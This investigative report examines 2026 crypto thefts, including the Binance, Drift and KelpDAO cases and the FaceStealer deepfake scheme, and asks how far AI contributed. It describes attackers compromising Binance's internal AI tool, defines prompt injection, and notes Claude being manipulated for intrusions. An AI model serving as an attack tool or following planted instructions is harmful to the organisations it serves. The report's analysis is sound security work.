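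Drift required several people to approve important changes. The thieves persuaded enough of them to sign, in advance, transactions that looked routine. Drift had just removed the waiting period between approving a change and carrying it out. The thieves also invented a token and traded it among themselves until Drift's software accepted it as collateral. On 1 April they used the signatures and took real assets.

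KelpDAO lost about $292 million through a bridge on 18 April. Bridges let people move assets between blockchains, usually by locking or destroying tokens on one and releasing equivalents on the other. The second blockchain can't read the first's records, so somebody has to confirm that the original tokens were locked or destroyed. KelpDAO relied on a single verifier. The attackers took over servers that supplied the verifier with data, and it approved a release of tokens to match a transaction that had never happened. If KelpDAO had required a second, independent verifier to agree, the attack would probably have failed.

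The thieves then used most of what they stole as collateral to borrow from Aave, the largest DeFi lending service. Investors feared that the collateral was worthless and pulled out about $9 billion in two days. Aave needed a rescue, according to a Bloomberg story that the Miami Herald ran as *Hackers armed with AI stoke fears for $130 billion crypto sector*.

TRM blamed North Korea for both thefts but thinks two different groups were responsible. It attributed KelpDAO to TraderTraitor, the FBI's name for a North Korean campaign of crypto thefts and the group behind it. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) notes that the FBI blamed the same group. TRM based its KelpDAO attribution on the source of the attack's funding. Some of the money came from an earlier TraderTraitor theft, and some traced back to a broker whom US prosecutors had charged with laundering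 for North Korean hackers. North Korea's foreign ministry called such allegations "absurd slander" (Roy, *North Korea denies TRM Labs data tying it to major crypto hacks*).

### What the panel's $7.5 billion measures

According to Basis Desk, the panel put the amount stolen in 2026 at more than $7.5 billion, out of $13 billion in a decade. Those figures can't cover all thieves, because Chainalysis estimates that thieves of every kind have taken $22.34 billion since 2021 alone, according to 品傳媒's *北韓駭客占今年加密駭案損失近89% Chainalysis：單起平均達1.86億美元* (2026).

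The panel's figures closely match estimates of North Korea's thefts, though. Chainalysis attributes $13.24 billion of that $22.34 billion to suspected North Korean hackers. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, published on 30 October, is an even closer match. It covers thefts since 2017 and gives $7.4 billion for 2026. The panel's figures are almost certainly for North Korea only, and either the speaker or one of the two articles left that out.

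The amounts also suggest that $7.5 billion is the figure for North Korea alone, not for all thieves. Binance set aside about $6.34 billion to cover its losses, so a total of $7.5 billion would leave roughly $1.2 billion for all other thefts over more than ten months. TRM counted nearly that much in the first half of the year, and Hacken counted almost exactly that much again between July and September. But $1.2 billion is about right for North Korea's other thefts, since Drift, KelpDAO and the $387 million theft from the exchange Bitget add up to $964 million.

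TRM's figures are more useful for estimating the total. TRM estimates that North Korea took 85% of all crypto stolen in 2026 up to late October, which implies a total of about $8.7 billion. The Binance theft would then account for about 73% of that total, and all other thefts for roughly $2.4 billion.

The Binance theft accounted for 73% of the losses in 2026, so the total is a poor measure of how common attacks were. Without that theft, losses would have been lower than in 2025 on most estimates. If every thief outside North Korea had stolen twice as much, it would have been a disaster for hundreds of projects, but the year's losses would have risen by only 15%, from $8.7 billion to $10 billion. In the first half of the year, the number of thefts rose by about 150% while losses fell by 58%.

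North Korea's share had been rising for years before people worried about AI-written exploits. TRM put it at under 10% in 2020 and 2021, 22% in 2022, 37% in 2023, 39% in 2024 and 64% in 2025. Chainalysis put it at 15% in 2021 and nearly 89% in 2026. The average loss per North Korean attack in Chainalysis's data also rose, from about $51 million to $186 million, but this is probably another effect of the Binance theft. Dividing TRM's $7.4 billion by that average gives about 40 attacks, and without the Binance theft the other 39 would average less than $30 million.

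### The argument that AI drove the rise

In June, Mitchell Amador, Immunefi's chief executive, spoke of a "vulnerability apocalypse", and a former crypto security chief called all of DeFi unsafe. Gerrit Hall, co-founder of the smart contract security company Firepan, told people to stop using DeFi because AI coding agents were improving so fast, according to DL News' *Crypto hackers armed with AI stand to make millions of dollars*.

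The more careful version of the argument applies Coates's point about costs to old code. Many DeFi projects have contracts that nobody has looked at for years but still hold some money. Gabi Urrutia of the security company Halborn argued that AI has made searching them much cheaper, and that it can do more damage just by finding known types of flaw faster and in more places. Stephen Ajayi of Hacken said attackers were probing thousands of contracts within minutes and trying the same exploits on many of them at once.

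The pattern of thefts fits this quite well. TRM found many more thefts, most of them small and most using flaws in contract code. The benchmarks had already shown that publicly available models could write such exploits for a few dollars.

The timing is also consistent with AI causing the increase, but only through ordinary models. TRM's figures imply 84 thefts in the first quarter of 2026, one more than in the first six months of 2025. The rise was therefore well under way before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Bloomberg found no evidence that the April thieves had access to it. If AI caused the increase, the thieves were probably using models already available to anyone, and the change came somewhat earlier than Mónica's three to six months.

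### Other explanations for the rise

In its own review of the half-year, TRM explains the rise without mentioning AI, citing the growing number of DeFi services, tokens and contracts that thieves can attack. That could account for a steady increase, but it would be surprising if the number of worthwhile targets had grown two and a half times in a year. Better detection by the companies that count the thefts could explain some more of the rise.

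Fast, repetitive attacks also don't show that hackers used AI, because scripts can produce them, and hackers have used scripts for decades. Ajayi himself said the pattern was consistent with either scripts or AI agents. The people who laundered the Binance money made about 40,000 transactions and moved funds to a new wallet every 25 seconds, according to the tracing company Elliptic. Its co-founder, Tom Robinson, thought this was probably ordinary automation overseen by people rather than an AI agent.

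The amounts stolen also don't fit the word "apocalypse". Immunefi reported in June that losses from DeFi exploits were $680.3 million, down 74% from a 2022 peak of $2.62 billion. That appears to compare half of 2026 with the whole of 2022, in which case the real fall is closer to 50%. Excluding Bybit, CertiK found that losses of all kinds in the first half of 2026 were about 28% higher than a year earlier, while TRM's rounded figures suggest a rise of very roughly 15%. Apart from the few giant thefts, thieves stole far more often but didn't take much more money.

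If AI had lowered the cost of an attempt, the median theft should have shrunk since early 2025, and thieves should have turned towards older contracts that hold less money. Measuring both changes would help to show whether AI caused the rise in small thefts from contracts. TRM's review gives the median for 2026 but not for 2025. AI probably contributed to the rise, but without those comparisons nobody can say whether it caused a tenth of the increase or most of it.

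The largest thefts, by contrast, have little in common. At Drift the thieves deceived people who could approve transactions, and at KelpDAO they fed a verifier false data. The Ledger devices that thieves drained in October apparently came from one reseller in Southeast Asia. Someone had opened them and added a chip that sent the owners' secrets out over a mobile connection, according to White, in *At least $86 million stolen via tampered Ledger hardware wallets*. That theft depended on altering the devices by hand and shipping them to buyers, so it is hard to see how an AI that writes exploits would have helped.

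Some large thefts did exploit bugs in code. In September a bug in the software of the Liquid Network, a blockchain linked to Bitcoin, let hackers swap worthless tokens for $320 million in bitcoin (Chainalysis, *How The $320M Exploit of Liquid Network Went Down*, 2026). The Coldcard fault was also in code. An AI model might find bugs like these, so it is more plausible that AI played a part in these thefts than in Drift or the Ledger implants. But people were finding such bugs and using them to steal long before they had AI to help.

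Hacken traced 88.3% of losses from April to June to compromised keys and signing systems. Flaws in smart contracts, the area where AI's skill has been best measured, accounted for 44 of the 67 thefts but only about 11% of the losses.

### Has anyone caught a thief using AI?

Nick Carlsen, a former FBI analyst who investigates North Korean thefts for TRM, told Bloomberg he "highly suspects" that the hackers used AI to engineer both the Drift and KelpDAO thefts. He suspects this because the hackers did things North Korea had never done before. TRM's written account of the two thefts is more cautious, saying that its analysts "have begun to speculate" that North Korean operators use AI for reconnaissance and social engineering.

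OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, presents the same suspicion as fact, stating that North Korean groups used AI in major breaches including Drift and KelpDAO. The entry is dated 23 April, five days after the KelpDAO theft. An AI model wrote the summary, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as the organisation's official view. The claim probably comes from journalists' reports of what investigators suspected, not from independent confirmation.

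The researchers Bloomberg interviewed said they judge whether hackers used AI by how sophisticated an attack was, what methods the thieves used and how hard the target would have been to identify. They also treated the abrupt rise in thefts as a clear sign of AI use, which is circular if the question is what caused the rise.

The sophistication of the thefts is also weak evidence that AI was involved. Drift's attackers had months to prepare, government backing and people willing to attend meetings. A well-funded team that has stolen crypto for nearly ten years could plausibly have come up with a new plan without AI. An experiment by Daejun Park and Matt Gleason, engineers at the venture capital firm a16z, gives slightly more reason to doubt AI's role. Their AI agent, which had studied past DeFi thefts, always found the flaw in a service but couldn't fully design a profitable exploit. They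 published the result on 28 April, ten days after the KelpDAO theft, and had not yet tested Mythos Preview. Thieves could still have used AI for research or to write convincing messages and done the rest themselves.

Among thefts from contract code, the most specific candidate for AI involvement is the one from Truebit, a DeFi service that lost $26 million through a pricing flaw in a contract more than five years old. Urrutia called it a likely case of AI-assisted theft because it was the kind of neglected target that AI makes easy to find. Several other researchers also speculated that AI was involved, but nobody has confirmed it.

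There is better evidence outside crypto. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had manipulated Claude in an attempt to infiltrate about 30 organisations, including financial institutions and government agencies, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic runs the model, so it could see what the attackers asked for. An investigator with only the blockchain can follow the stolen money for years, which is why the attribution to North Korea is fairly strong, but the blockchain doesn't record who or what wrote the exploit. To show that a thief used AI, an investigator would need the AI company's logs, the thief's computer or tools left on a victim's system.

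For Drift, KelpDAO and Truebit, the published evidence supports only a suspicion that the thieves used AI. Binance is a partial exception, because its investigation described the hijacking of an AI tool, though the tool was Binance's own. The lack of proof is only weak evidence that thieves don't use AI, since even a thief who used it constantly might leave none. But the confident statements in the press go well beyond what investigators have found.

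### Thefts since the warning

CertiK recorded 63 incidents and $268.2 million in losses in November, according to *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Rivas, 2026). The security company PeckShield counted 64 incidents and $268.8 million in losses (CoinLab, *PeckShield*, 2026). CertiK's incident count was 34.4% lower than in October, which implies about 96 incidents that month.

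By the time of the warning, most of November had passed and the month's largest theft had happened. Thieves took about $133 million from the French bank Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, which had published a statement about the theft by 4 November. They took the money from the bank's own account and used crypto to move it, so it is debatable whether this was a crypto hack. Without this theft, CertiK's total for the month falls to $135.2 million.

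Removing the bank also lowers the average loss from compromised wallets from $18.9 million to about $7.5 million. CertiK attributed 11 of the month's incidents to compromised wallets, and the bank must be one of them because CertiK's other categories are too small to contain it. Losses from the 34 incidents that CertiK classed as exploits averaged about $632,000 and totaled $21.5 million, or 8% of the month's losses.

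PeckShield's list of November's largest thefts gives no dates, so it is harder to tell which came after the 18th. The largest after Arkéa was the theft of about $49 million from the Brazilian exchange Mercado Bitcoin, the tenth-largest of the year. The list also includes $15.5 million stolen from the investment firm Abraxas Capital through a compromised access key for a trading service.

Molly White, who keeps a running record of crypto's failures, had added several smaller cases by early December, some of which may also predate the warning. White reports that Chainflip, a service for swapping between blockchains, lost $12 million in a transaction signed with its own key (*Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise*). Bridge exploits cost the gaming project Fusionist about $1.87 million and the Cyber network almost $1 million. White also describes an attack on Hydration, a DeFi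 blockchain, in which the attacker forged a price to make a small deposit appear to be worth billions, then borrowed about $2.23 million against it.

So far there is no sign of a jump. November's 63 incidents were slightly above CertiK's average of 57 a month for the first half of the year and well below October's total. But little more than two weeks of thefts, many without firm dates, are weak evidence for or against a one-year forecast.

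## The Binance theft of October 2026

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. Binance's own investigation found that the attackers had used an AI tool, whereas outsiders only suspect that AI was involved in the Drift, KelpDAO and Truebit cases. The Binance case therefore offers a better chance than most to see what AI contributed to a very large theft.

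Most of what the public knows comes from the company. Binance (2026) published its initial findings on 3 November, five days after the theft, and said independent security firms would review them. Its account had already changed once and could easily change again. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, posted a few hours after the theft, suggested that the attackers had come in through one engineer's laptop. By the next day, Greig reported, the company had found "additional points of breach", and its chief executive, Richard Teng, said the attackers had destroyed their tools and traces as they went.

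Binance also has an interest in making the attack sound hard to stop, and it called the attack "highly sophisticated" in its report. But the company also made embarrassing admissions, including that halting withdrawals didn't stop the theft, which makes the report more believable.

### From a tampered download to the wallet team

In June an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallet systems wanted to install a popular AI coding tool. He looked for it on a search engine and ended up with a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that developers use to install other software. The hackers had put their version in an advertisement, so it appeared above the real one in the search results, according to a person familiar with the incident quoted in AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), a Reuters story. (The $8 billion is in Singapore dollars.)

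Binance's security team noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. This removed the hackers' access, but they had already learned what the engineer did and which colleagues worked on the wallets with him.

In September the attackers reached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job and had mentioned Binance in his profile on a legitimate recruitment site. Someone posing as a project director arranged two interviews, one with a supposed HR representative and one with the supposed chief executive of a company that didn't exist. The first was a live video call. The interviewer also shared a social media account with personal photos and videos, which Binance considered more deceptive than anything it had seen. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, describes the second interview as a video call, while Landymore (2026),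 in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, says it was over text.

The supposed employer then gave the engineer a coding test whose files contained malware. The malware replaced one of the engineer's development tools with a version that took commands from the hackers. Binance's security software failed to detect it, and the hackers removed traces of how they had got in, according to *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026).

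They kept this access for at least 20 days before the next known step. Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, suggested in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (13 November) that such breaches can last partly because an employee who suspects an interview was fake can report it only by admitting that they were looking for another job. Segal had no information on whether this happened at Binance.

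On 20 October the attackers used the second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Reuters' wording suggests that one of these developers was the engineer from June, whose computer Binance had already replaced. In the process the attackers found a token, a stored credential that allowed its holder to deploy containers (self-contained packages for running software), according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026).

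Nine days later they used the second wallet developer's computer and credentials stolen from the first to deploy their own container. The script inside it reached the internal service that signs transactions for Binance's wallets.

### Nearly four hours on 29 October

Binance's report gives the order of the main transfers. Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* adds some times and the transfers on the Tron network.

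| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:05 to 20:09 | Five hot wallets send 233.46 million XRP |
| 20:10 | Wallets on Solana and Optimism send about 970,500 SOL and 44.2 million OP |
| 20:20 | A hot wallet sends 18,270 bitcoin |
| After 20:20 | A hot wallet on Tron sends 612.7 million USDT, a dollar stablecoin, and 46.4 million TRX; the thieves gain partial control of an Ethereum wallet |
| 23:56 | The last unauthorised transfer, of 2,961.9 ether, goes through |
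| 00:10 | Binance cancels the thieves' permission over an Ethereum wallet |

By Greig's figures, the transfers of XRP, SOL and OP came to almost $400 million, and the bitcoin to $1.4 billion. Binance received an internal alert about large transfers after the first group and before the bitcoin left, so about 94% of the money was still in Binance's wallets then.

With the USDT, the total is about $2.4 billion, which leaves roughly $3.9 billion. If no other very large transfers took place on other networks, most of that must have left through Ethereum. The last transfer was a small part of this amount and had been waiting for the network to process it, so most of the money could have left well before 23:56.

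TRM Labs believes the final preparations took around 36 hours. They began when the main operator received three small withdrawals from Tornado Cash, a service that hides where crypto came from. The thieves also tested their code on another wallet about four hours before the theft. The unseen work of getting into Binance had started in June.

### How the money left without a stolen key

In its first statement, Binance said it had found no evidence that anyone had obtained a private key. The hot wallet involved in the Ethereum theft used multi-party computation, in which several machines each hold part of the key and produce signatures together. The whole key never exists in one place, so a thief who breaks into one machine can't copy it.

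This protects well against copying, but much less well against someone who has reached the service that requests the signatures. An exchange normally checks a withdrawal against the customer's balance and its own limits before signing the payment. The attackers bypassed the normal withdrawal process and submitted transactions directly to the signing service. The signatures they got back were genuine, so the blockchains accepted the transactions.

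On Ethereum, the thieves also used EIP-7702, a feature that lets an account's owner authorise a smart contract to act on the account's behalf without sharing the private key. The feature has ordinary uses, such as combining several actions into one transaction. The thieves submitted 50 signing transactions to set up such permissions for a contract they controlled.

Halting withdrawals didn't work because the permissions were recorded on Ethereum, and the thieves' contract could keep moving money without going through Binance's withdrawal system. Binance also shut down its hot wallet services, but that left the permissions in place.

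To cancel them, Binance had to sign new transactions from the affected wallet. If the wallet had used a single private key, someone with access to it could have signed immediately. But the wallet used multi-party computation, so nobody had the whole key, and the team had to work out a special procedure during the theft. This setup protected the key from being copied but slowed the response. Binance would presumably have lost less if it had prepared and rehearsed the procedure beforehand.

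### Who bears the loss

Binance and its partners froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. A freeze stops the thieves from moving the money but doesn't return it to Binance, and the dollar value will change with market prices. The other $3.49 billion or so will be much harder to get back. Greig reported that Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy assistant director in the FBI's Cyber Division, thought about half the stolen money had already moved so many times that recovering more would be extremely difficult.

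Binance promised to cover all customers' losses from company money and its emergency fund. On 31 October it said it held enough of the same assets to replace 90% of what was missing, according to ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack* (2026). Its later report gives 98% for the same date and says the company was still buying the remaining assets, which were harder to find on the market. Customers couldn't deposit or withdraw until Sunday 1 November.

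Kathryn Westmore, director of financial crime at the trade body UK Finance, told Newsweek that the security of users' own devices would have affected whether thieves targeted their wallets. But Binance said the thieves emptied the company's own hot wallets, in which case customers' device security would have made no difference.

### The FBI's case against TraderTraitor

On 31 October, two days after the theft, the FBI said North Korea was responsible and tied the attack to TraderTraitor. The US Secret Service also blamed the group that weekend. The FBI had already blamed TraderTraitor for the thefts from Bybit in 2025 and KelpDAO in April 2026. The Binance theft was more than four times the size of Bybit's, which had been the largest.

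Kim Yo Jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, denied the accusation on 2 November. She called it an "absurd" attempt to damage the country's image and accused the US itself of confiscating stolen crypto. She was apparently referring to $15 billion in bitcoin that the US Justice Department had seized in a case against the chairman of a Cambodian conglomerate.

North Korea would probably deny the theft whether or not it was responsible, so its denial is weak evidence against the attribution. Binance's report doesn't independently support the attribution either, because it cites the FBI. However, several crypto experts saw the hallmarks of a North Korean theft before the FBI's announcement, and Greig noted that the tactics resembled those of dozens of North Korean attacks over the past five years. Other groups can copy tactics, but the FBI also published a list of addresses holding the stolen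 money, which tracing companies can compare with earlier thefts. The attribution is probably right, though no court has tested it.

### Laundering on autopilot

The FBI saw the thieves converting most of the stolen assets into ether and expected them to use DeFi and instant swap services next. It asked exchanges, DeFi companies and the operators of computers that run blockchains to block transactions from the listed addresses. Several platforms replied that they were decentralised and couldn't stop anyone from transacting.

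The roughly 40,000 transactions that Elliptic counted went through about 12,000 wallets on 11 blockchains. At one new wallet every 25 seconds, 12,000 wallets would take about 83 hours. That is nearly all the time between the theft and 2 November, when Greig reported the count, so the laundering must have run almost without a break. Screening was also difficult, because a wallet could pass an exchange's check and receive stolen money hours later.

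An ordinary script would produce this regular timing. Elliptic's Tom Robinson said the laundering was "on autopilot", but doubted that an AI agent was running it. Pierce Vaughn of Chainalysis similarly described procedures prepared in advance, with the next stage starting once a wallet received funds. An AI agent would be an odd choice for this work because it would cost more than a script and behave less predictably, and the steps don't require much judgement.

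The thieves may not have laundered the money themselves. Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers for the security company DTEX, said TraderTraitor usually passes stolen funds very quickly to Chinese money launderers, who pay a lump sum or a percentage and take on the risk that someone will freeze the money. Vaughn, however, attributed the automation to TraderTraitor. If Barnhart is right, even proof that AI ran the laundering would reveal little about how the thieves got into Binance.

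### What the AI tool did

Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the techniques in the attack. The tool was involved on 20 October, when the attackers took over the two wallet developers' systems. Binance has since rebuilt the tool. Reuters, Constantin and Radar Digital describe this step, but none names the tool, explains what Binance's staff used it for or says what the attackers did with it. Binance said it would keep some technical details confidential so that other attackers couldn't use them. That is reasonable, but it makes AI's contribution very hard to judge.

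The tool may have mattered only because it had access to other engineers' systems, in which case any trusted program with the same access would have done just as well. The attackers might instead have asked it questions, as an employee would, to find the valuable systems faster. They might have used prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material an AI agent reads so that the agent follows them. Or they might have given the tool a broad goal and let it carry out part of the intrusion on its own. Only the last possibility would do much to support Mónica's claim that AI can now carry out multi-step intrusions, and the published findings don't make it any more likely than the others.

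Segal told The Jerusalem Post, "The new thing here is not that the attacker had AI ..." He said none of the other steps required a model. Those steps were a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad.

Segal relied on the public record and was not one of Binance's investigators. His company sells a system for detecting suspicious activity on video calls. However, his advice on fake interviews does little to promote that product, because he recommended running unfamiliar code on a disposable virtual machine instead of relying on detection. His list of steps matches Binance's report. TraderTraitor had already robbed Bybit in early 2025, when AI tools were much weaker.

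Although the attack didn't require AI, the attackers could still have used it to write the malware, the recruiter's messages or the code that ran on Ethereum. Landymore speculated that AI might have generated the photos and videos on the interviewer's social media account. The attackers destroyed many of their traces, so investigators may never find out whether they used AI.

AI also figures in the June breach, but only because the engineer wanted an AI coding tool. Landymore's headline greatly overstates this by saying the theft happened because Binance's employees were "vibe coding" (having AI write software from plain-language requests). The tampered program was Homebrew, which developers used long before AI coding tools existed, and a fake advertisement for any other popular program could have worked just as well. The hackers used the AI tool to reach the developers' systems, and still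 needed stolen credentials and another nine days to reach the signing service. Constantin leaves out these steps in saying that they used the tool to take control of the exchange's wallets.

Changpeng Zhao, Binance's founder and former chief executive, said after the theft that AI was "just making hacking so much easier now". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) presented this as Zhao blaming AI for the breach, but his quoted words were a general remark about hacking. Zhao would also find it more comfortable to blame AI than an overly broad permission. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, was more careful about timing, predicting that AI would soon "turbocharge" thefts like this one.

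Zhao later told the Oxford Union that crypto suffers three or four hacks a day as AI helps attackers, according to *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day* (Ingham, 2026). CertiK's counts work out to about three a day in October, an unusually bad month, but fewer than two a day in the first half of the year. Zhao's figure is therefore reasonable for October but too high for 2026 as a whole.

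### How the case fits the panel's claims

At Breakpoint, Coates treated the Binance theft mainly as an example of what North Korean hackers can do, and it is a strong one. The attackers spent about five months on one company. They lost access to the first engineer's computer in June, came back through a colleague in September and returned to the wallet team in October. Someone also had to pass as an HR representative on a live video call.

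The case is much weaker support for Mónica's claim about autonomous attacks. The intrusion had multiple steps, but people did at least some of the work, and nobody has published evidence that an AI model planned or directed the rest. The timing is also weak evidence. The first breach happened in June, within the mid-May to mid-August period when Mónica said AI tools changed, but hackers have been tampering with software downloads for many years.

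Coates's claim that cheaper attacks expose smaller projects also has little to do with Binance, which was worth attacking even when attacks were expensive. The company says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026. If each was a serious attempt and the October theft was the 58th, the thieves gained an average of $60 million per attempt, based on the roughly $3.5 billion that wasn't frozen. Some of the 57 were probably minor, which would raise the average for serious attempts, though launderers would take a share. A few skilled people working for several months would still cost far less than that. In the inequality *pV* > *C*, AI could cut *C* to nearly nothing without changing North Korea's decision to attack Binance. AI would matter more if it raised *p* or let the same people run many more attempts at once.

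## Deepfake calls, false recruiters and infiltrated staff

The thieves who robbed Binance got back into the company through a sham job interview. Attacks like this work because the attacker pretends to be someone the target has reason to trust. On a video or phone call, the attacker might pose as a colleague or a well-known investor, perhaps using a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a real person's face or voice. A false recruiter offers an employee a better job and uses the interview to get malicious software onto their computer. North Korea also has its own people take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities and hand over most of their wages to the government.

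AI can help with all of this by imitating faces and voices, writing fluent messages in a language the attacker barely speaks, and inventing a CV with a matching photograph. But people carried out similar deceptions for years without it. AI makes a difference if it helps attackers fool people who would otherwise have been suspicious, or if it lets the same number of attackers approach many more targets.

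### Coates's ranking of the threats

According to Solana Compass's summary of Coates's August interview with CoinDesk, AI-made impersonation of trusted contacts is now a bigger risk to crypto users than bugs in smart contracts. That may well be Coates's view, but Coates's quoted words don't go quite that far, and CoinDesk said only that the biggest threats are increasingly "not just" contract exploits.

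Coates argued that many crypto thefts start with an ordinary security failure at a company that exposes a key. Thieves have a strong incentive to look for any such mistake because their victims can't reverse the payments. He expected AI to make deception much worse, with phone calls in the voices of people the target knows, and he saw no reason this wouldn't happen on an enormous scale. He thought everyone would eventually fall for a trick like this, however careful they were.

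The thefts of 2026 give some support to both Mónica's emphasis on exploits and Coates's view. Most of the thefts used flaws in contract code, but attacks on keys and signing systems took most of the money. AI-made impersonation probably accounts for a much smaller share of the losses, because thieves can compromise a key without deceiving anyone and don't need AI to deceive people.

The evidence about AI itself is stronger for the danger Mónica describes. Researchers have used hundreds of real cases to test how well AI exploits contracts, while Coates's prediction about phone calls depends mostly on his own judgement. A small lending service with public code and hardly any staff should probably worry more about exploits, and someone with their savings in a phone wallet should worry more about a convincing call.

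### The $400 million stolen through fake video calls

According to Basis Desk, the panel also heard that North Korean operatives had stolen $400 million using deepfake video calls. The figure almost certainly comes from a U.S. Department of Justice press release, *Justice Department Announces Actions to Disrupt North Korea’s Massive Theft of Cryptocurrency* (2026), dated 12 November, three days before the conference opened. The release is about FaceStealer, the FBI's name for a North Korean scheme that took more than $400 million in 18 months.

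The FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026) describes how the scheme spread from one victim to the next. The hackers took over a victim's messaging accounts and invited the victim's contacts to a video meeting on a site that imitated Zoom, Teams or Google Meet. Matthews (2026) reported in *The 6 stages of FaceStealer* that the hackers could use old messages to make the invitation more convincing. When the contact joined, they saw the person they expected. The hackers then faked a technical problem, and the supposed fix infected the contact's computer. They also recorded the contact's webcam, which gave them footage to use on the next target. The FBI seized more than 900 of these recordings.

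The hackers didn't need AI to show this footage, because it was real. A recording can't hold a conversation, which is presumably why the supposed fault appeared within seconds and affected the sound. The hackers could instead show a deepfake of a prominent person in the crypto industry, according to CyberSec24's *FBI Seizes Deepfake Video-Call Crypto Theft Network* (2026), which summarises The Hacker News' *FBI Says North Korean Hackers Stole Over $400 Million in Crypto* (2026). The Justice Department called the campaign "Super Intelligence-Enabled", using the Trump administration's term for AI.

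The US government says AI played a part. But the $400 million covers the whole scheme, including calls that used only real footage, so "stolen using deepfake video calls" probably overstates what the deepfakes contributed.

FaceStealer is better evidence for Coates's broader point about deception. The scheme took an average of about $67 million a quarter, nearly as much as the $84 million or so that Hacken's figures imply was lost to all smart contract flaws from April to June. The comparison is rough, since the scheme's takings surely varied and a single bug can cost far more, as the flaw in the Liquid Network's software did in September, when it cost $320 million.

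The FBI says that in several cases the hackers waited months, or more than a year, before taking the money, so that the victim's balance could grow. This makes Mónica's forecast harder to test, because some of the thefts in the year to November 2027 may come from computers that hackers compromised before the panel met, using the methods of 2025.

The group behind FaceStealer is probably not the one that robbed Binance. The FBI lists CryptoCore as one of the names for the FaceStealer hackers, and Michael Barnhart, the DTEX researcher, told Greig that CryptoCore and TraderTraitor handle stolen money differently. Researchers sometimes disagree about how to divide North Korean hackers into groups, but North Korea seems to have more than one team that can steal hundreds of millions of dollars.

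### Whether the figure refers to Bitget

The exchange Bitget lost more than $387 million on 24 September 2026, also apparently to North Korean hackers. A reader could easily take the panel's figure of $400 million for a rounded version of that loss.

Bitget's chief executive, Gracy Chen, said in a three-hour livestream soon after the theft that attackers had breached a backend system that processed wallet transactions. Bitget's account doesn't involve a video call. The attackers used a flaw in the system to make fraudulent withdrawals look legitimate and didn't steal any private keys, according to *North Korea accused of plundering Bitget for $387 million* (Grigera Naón, 2026). The thieves in the Binance case also got a company's own systems to approve the payments.

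The amounts also make it unlikely that the FBI's total includes Bitget's losses, which Bitget initially estimated at $387.5 million. If a total only slightly above $400 million included them, FaceStealer would have taken little more than $12.5 million from everyone else in 18 months, which is implausibly little for a scheme with more than 900 recorded victims.

Greig (2026) reported in *Crypto CEO accuses North Korea of stealing $387 million from Bitget platform* that Chen blamed North Korea on the basis of internet addresses, patterns of behaviour and traces on the blockchain. Outside investigators also found links to earlier thefts by Lazarus Group, researchers' name for North Korean state hackers. Bitget said its $464 million protection fund would cover the losses. It offered platforms 5% for freezing stolen funds and another 5% if Bitget recovered the money.

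The attribution came within about a day, while Bitget was still working with the security firms Mandiant and SlowMist, so it was less certain than the FBI's case on Binance. The evidence that the hackers used AI is weaker still. Chen's account, as Greig reported it, mentions neither AI nor a deepfake, and it explains how the money left but not how the hackers first reached the backend system. They may have deceived an employee to get there or used AI to find the flaw, but Bitget's early statements give no reason to think they did either.

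### Fake interviews before current AI

A job interview is useful cover for an attacker because it gives an engineer an ordinary reason to open a stranger's files. Real companies send coding tests to applicants, and a candidate who wants the job has good reason to cooperate.

North Korean hackers were using this cover well before current AI. In March 2022 thieves took more than $500 million from Ronin, a bridge used by the online game Axie Infinity. The Block later reported that they had got in through a fake job offer to an engineer at the game's developer, after several rounds of interviews with a company that didn't exist. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft, which happened eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The success of a similar trick at Binance is therefore not evidence that AI made it possible.

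AI could still make false recruiters more common. One person with a good language model can keep up many more conversations in fluent English than they could alone, and can give each invented company a website and staff profiles. If this is happening, false recruiters should be contacting employees more often. Most of these attempts fail and never become news, so comparing the number of attempts before 2022 with the number in 2026 would be a better measure of AI's effect than the few thefts that succeeded.

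### North Korean remote workers and the sanctions

North Korea's remote workers mostly want the salary. They apply for IT jobs under stolen or invented identities, often with help from people in the employer's country. Helpers in the US run "laptop farms", where they keep company laptops switched on so that workers abroad seem to be logging in from American addresses.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Coordinated Actions to Combat North Korean Remote IT Worker* (2026), published on 13 October, reports that the schemes had affected more than 70 US companies. Prosecutors charged 14 people, and investigators carried out operations at more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas and seized about 187 devices.

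The sanctions that the panel mentioned came two weeks later. Basis Desk reports that they targeted 11 individuals, but the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* lists 10 individuals and one entity. The entity is the First Financial and Technical Development Center, and six of the individuals had links to it, according to The Korea Times' *US sanctions N. Korean network accused of defrauding businesses* (2026).

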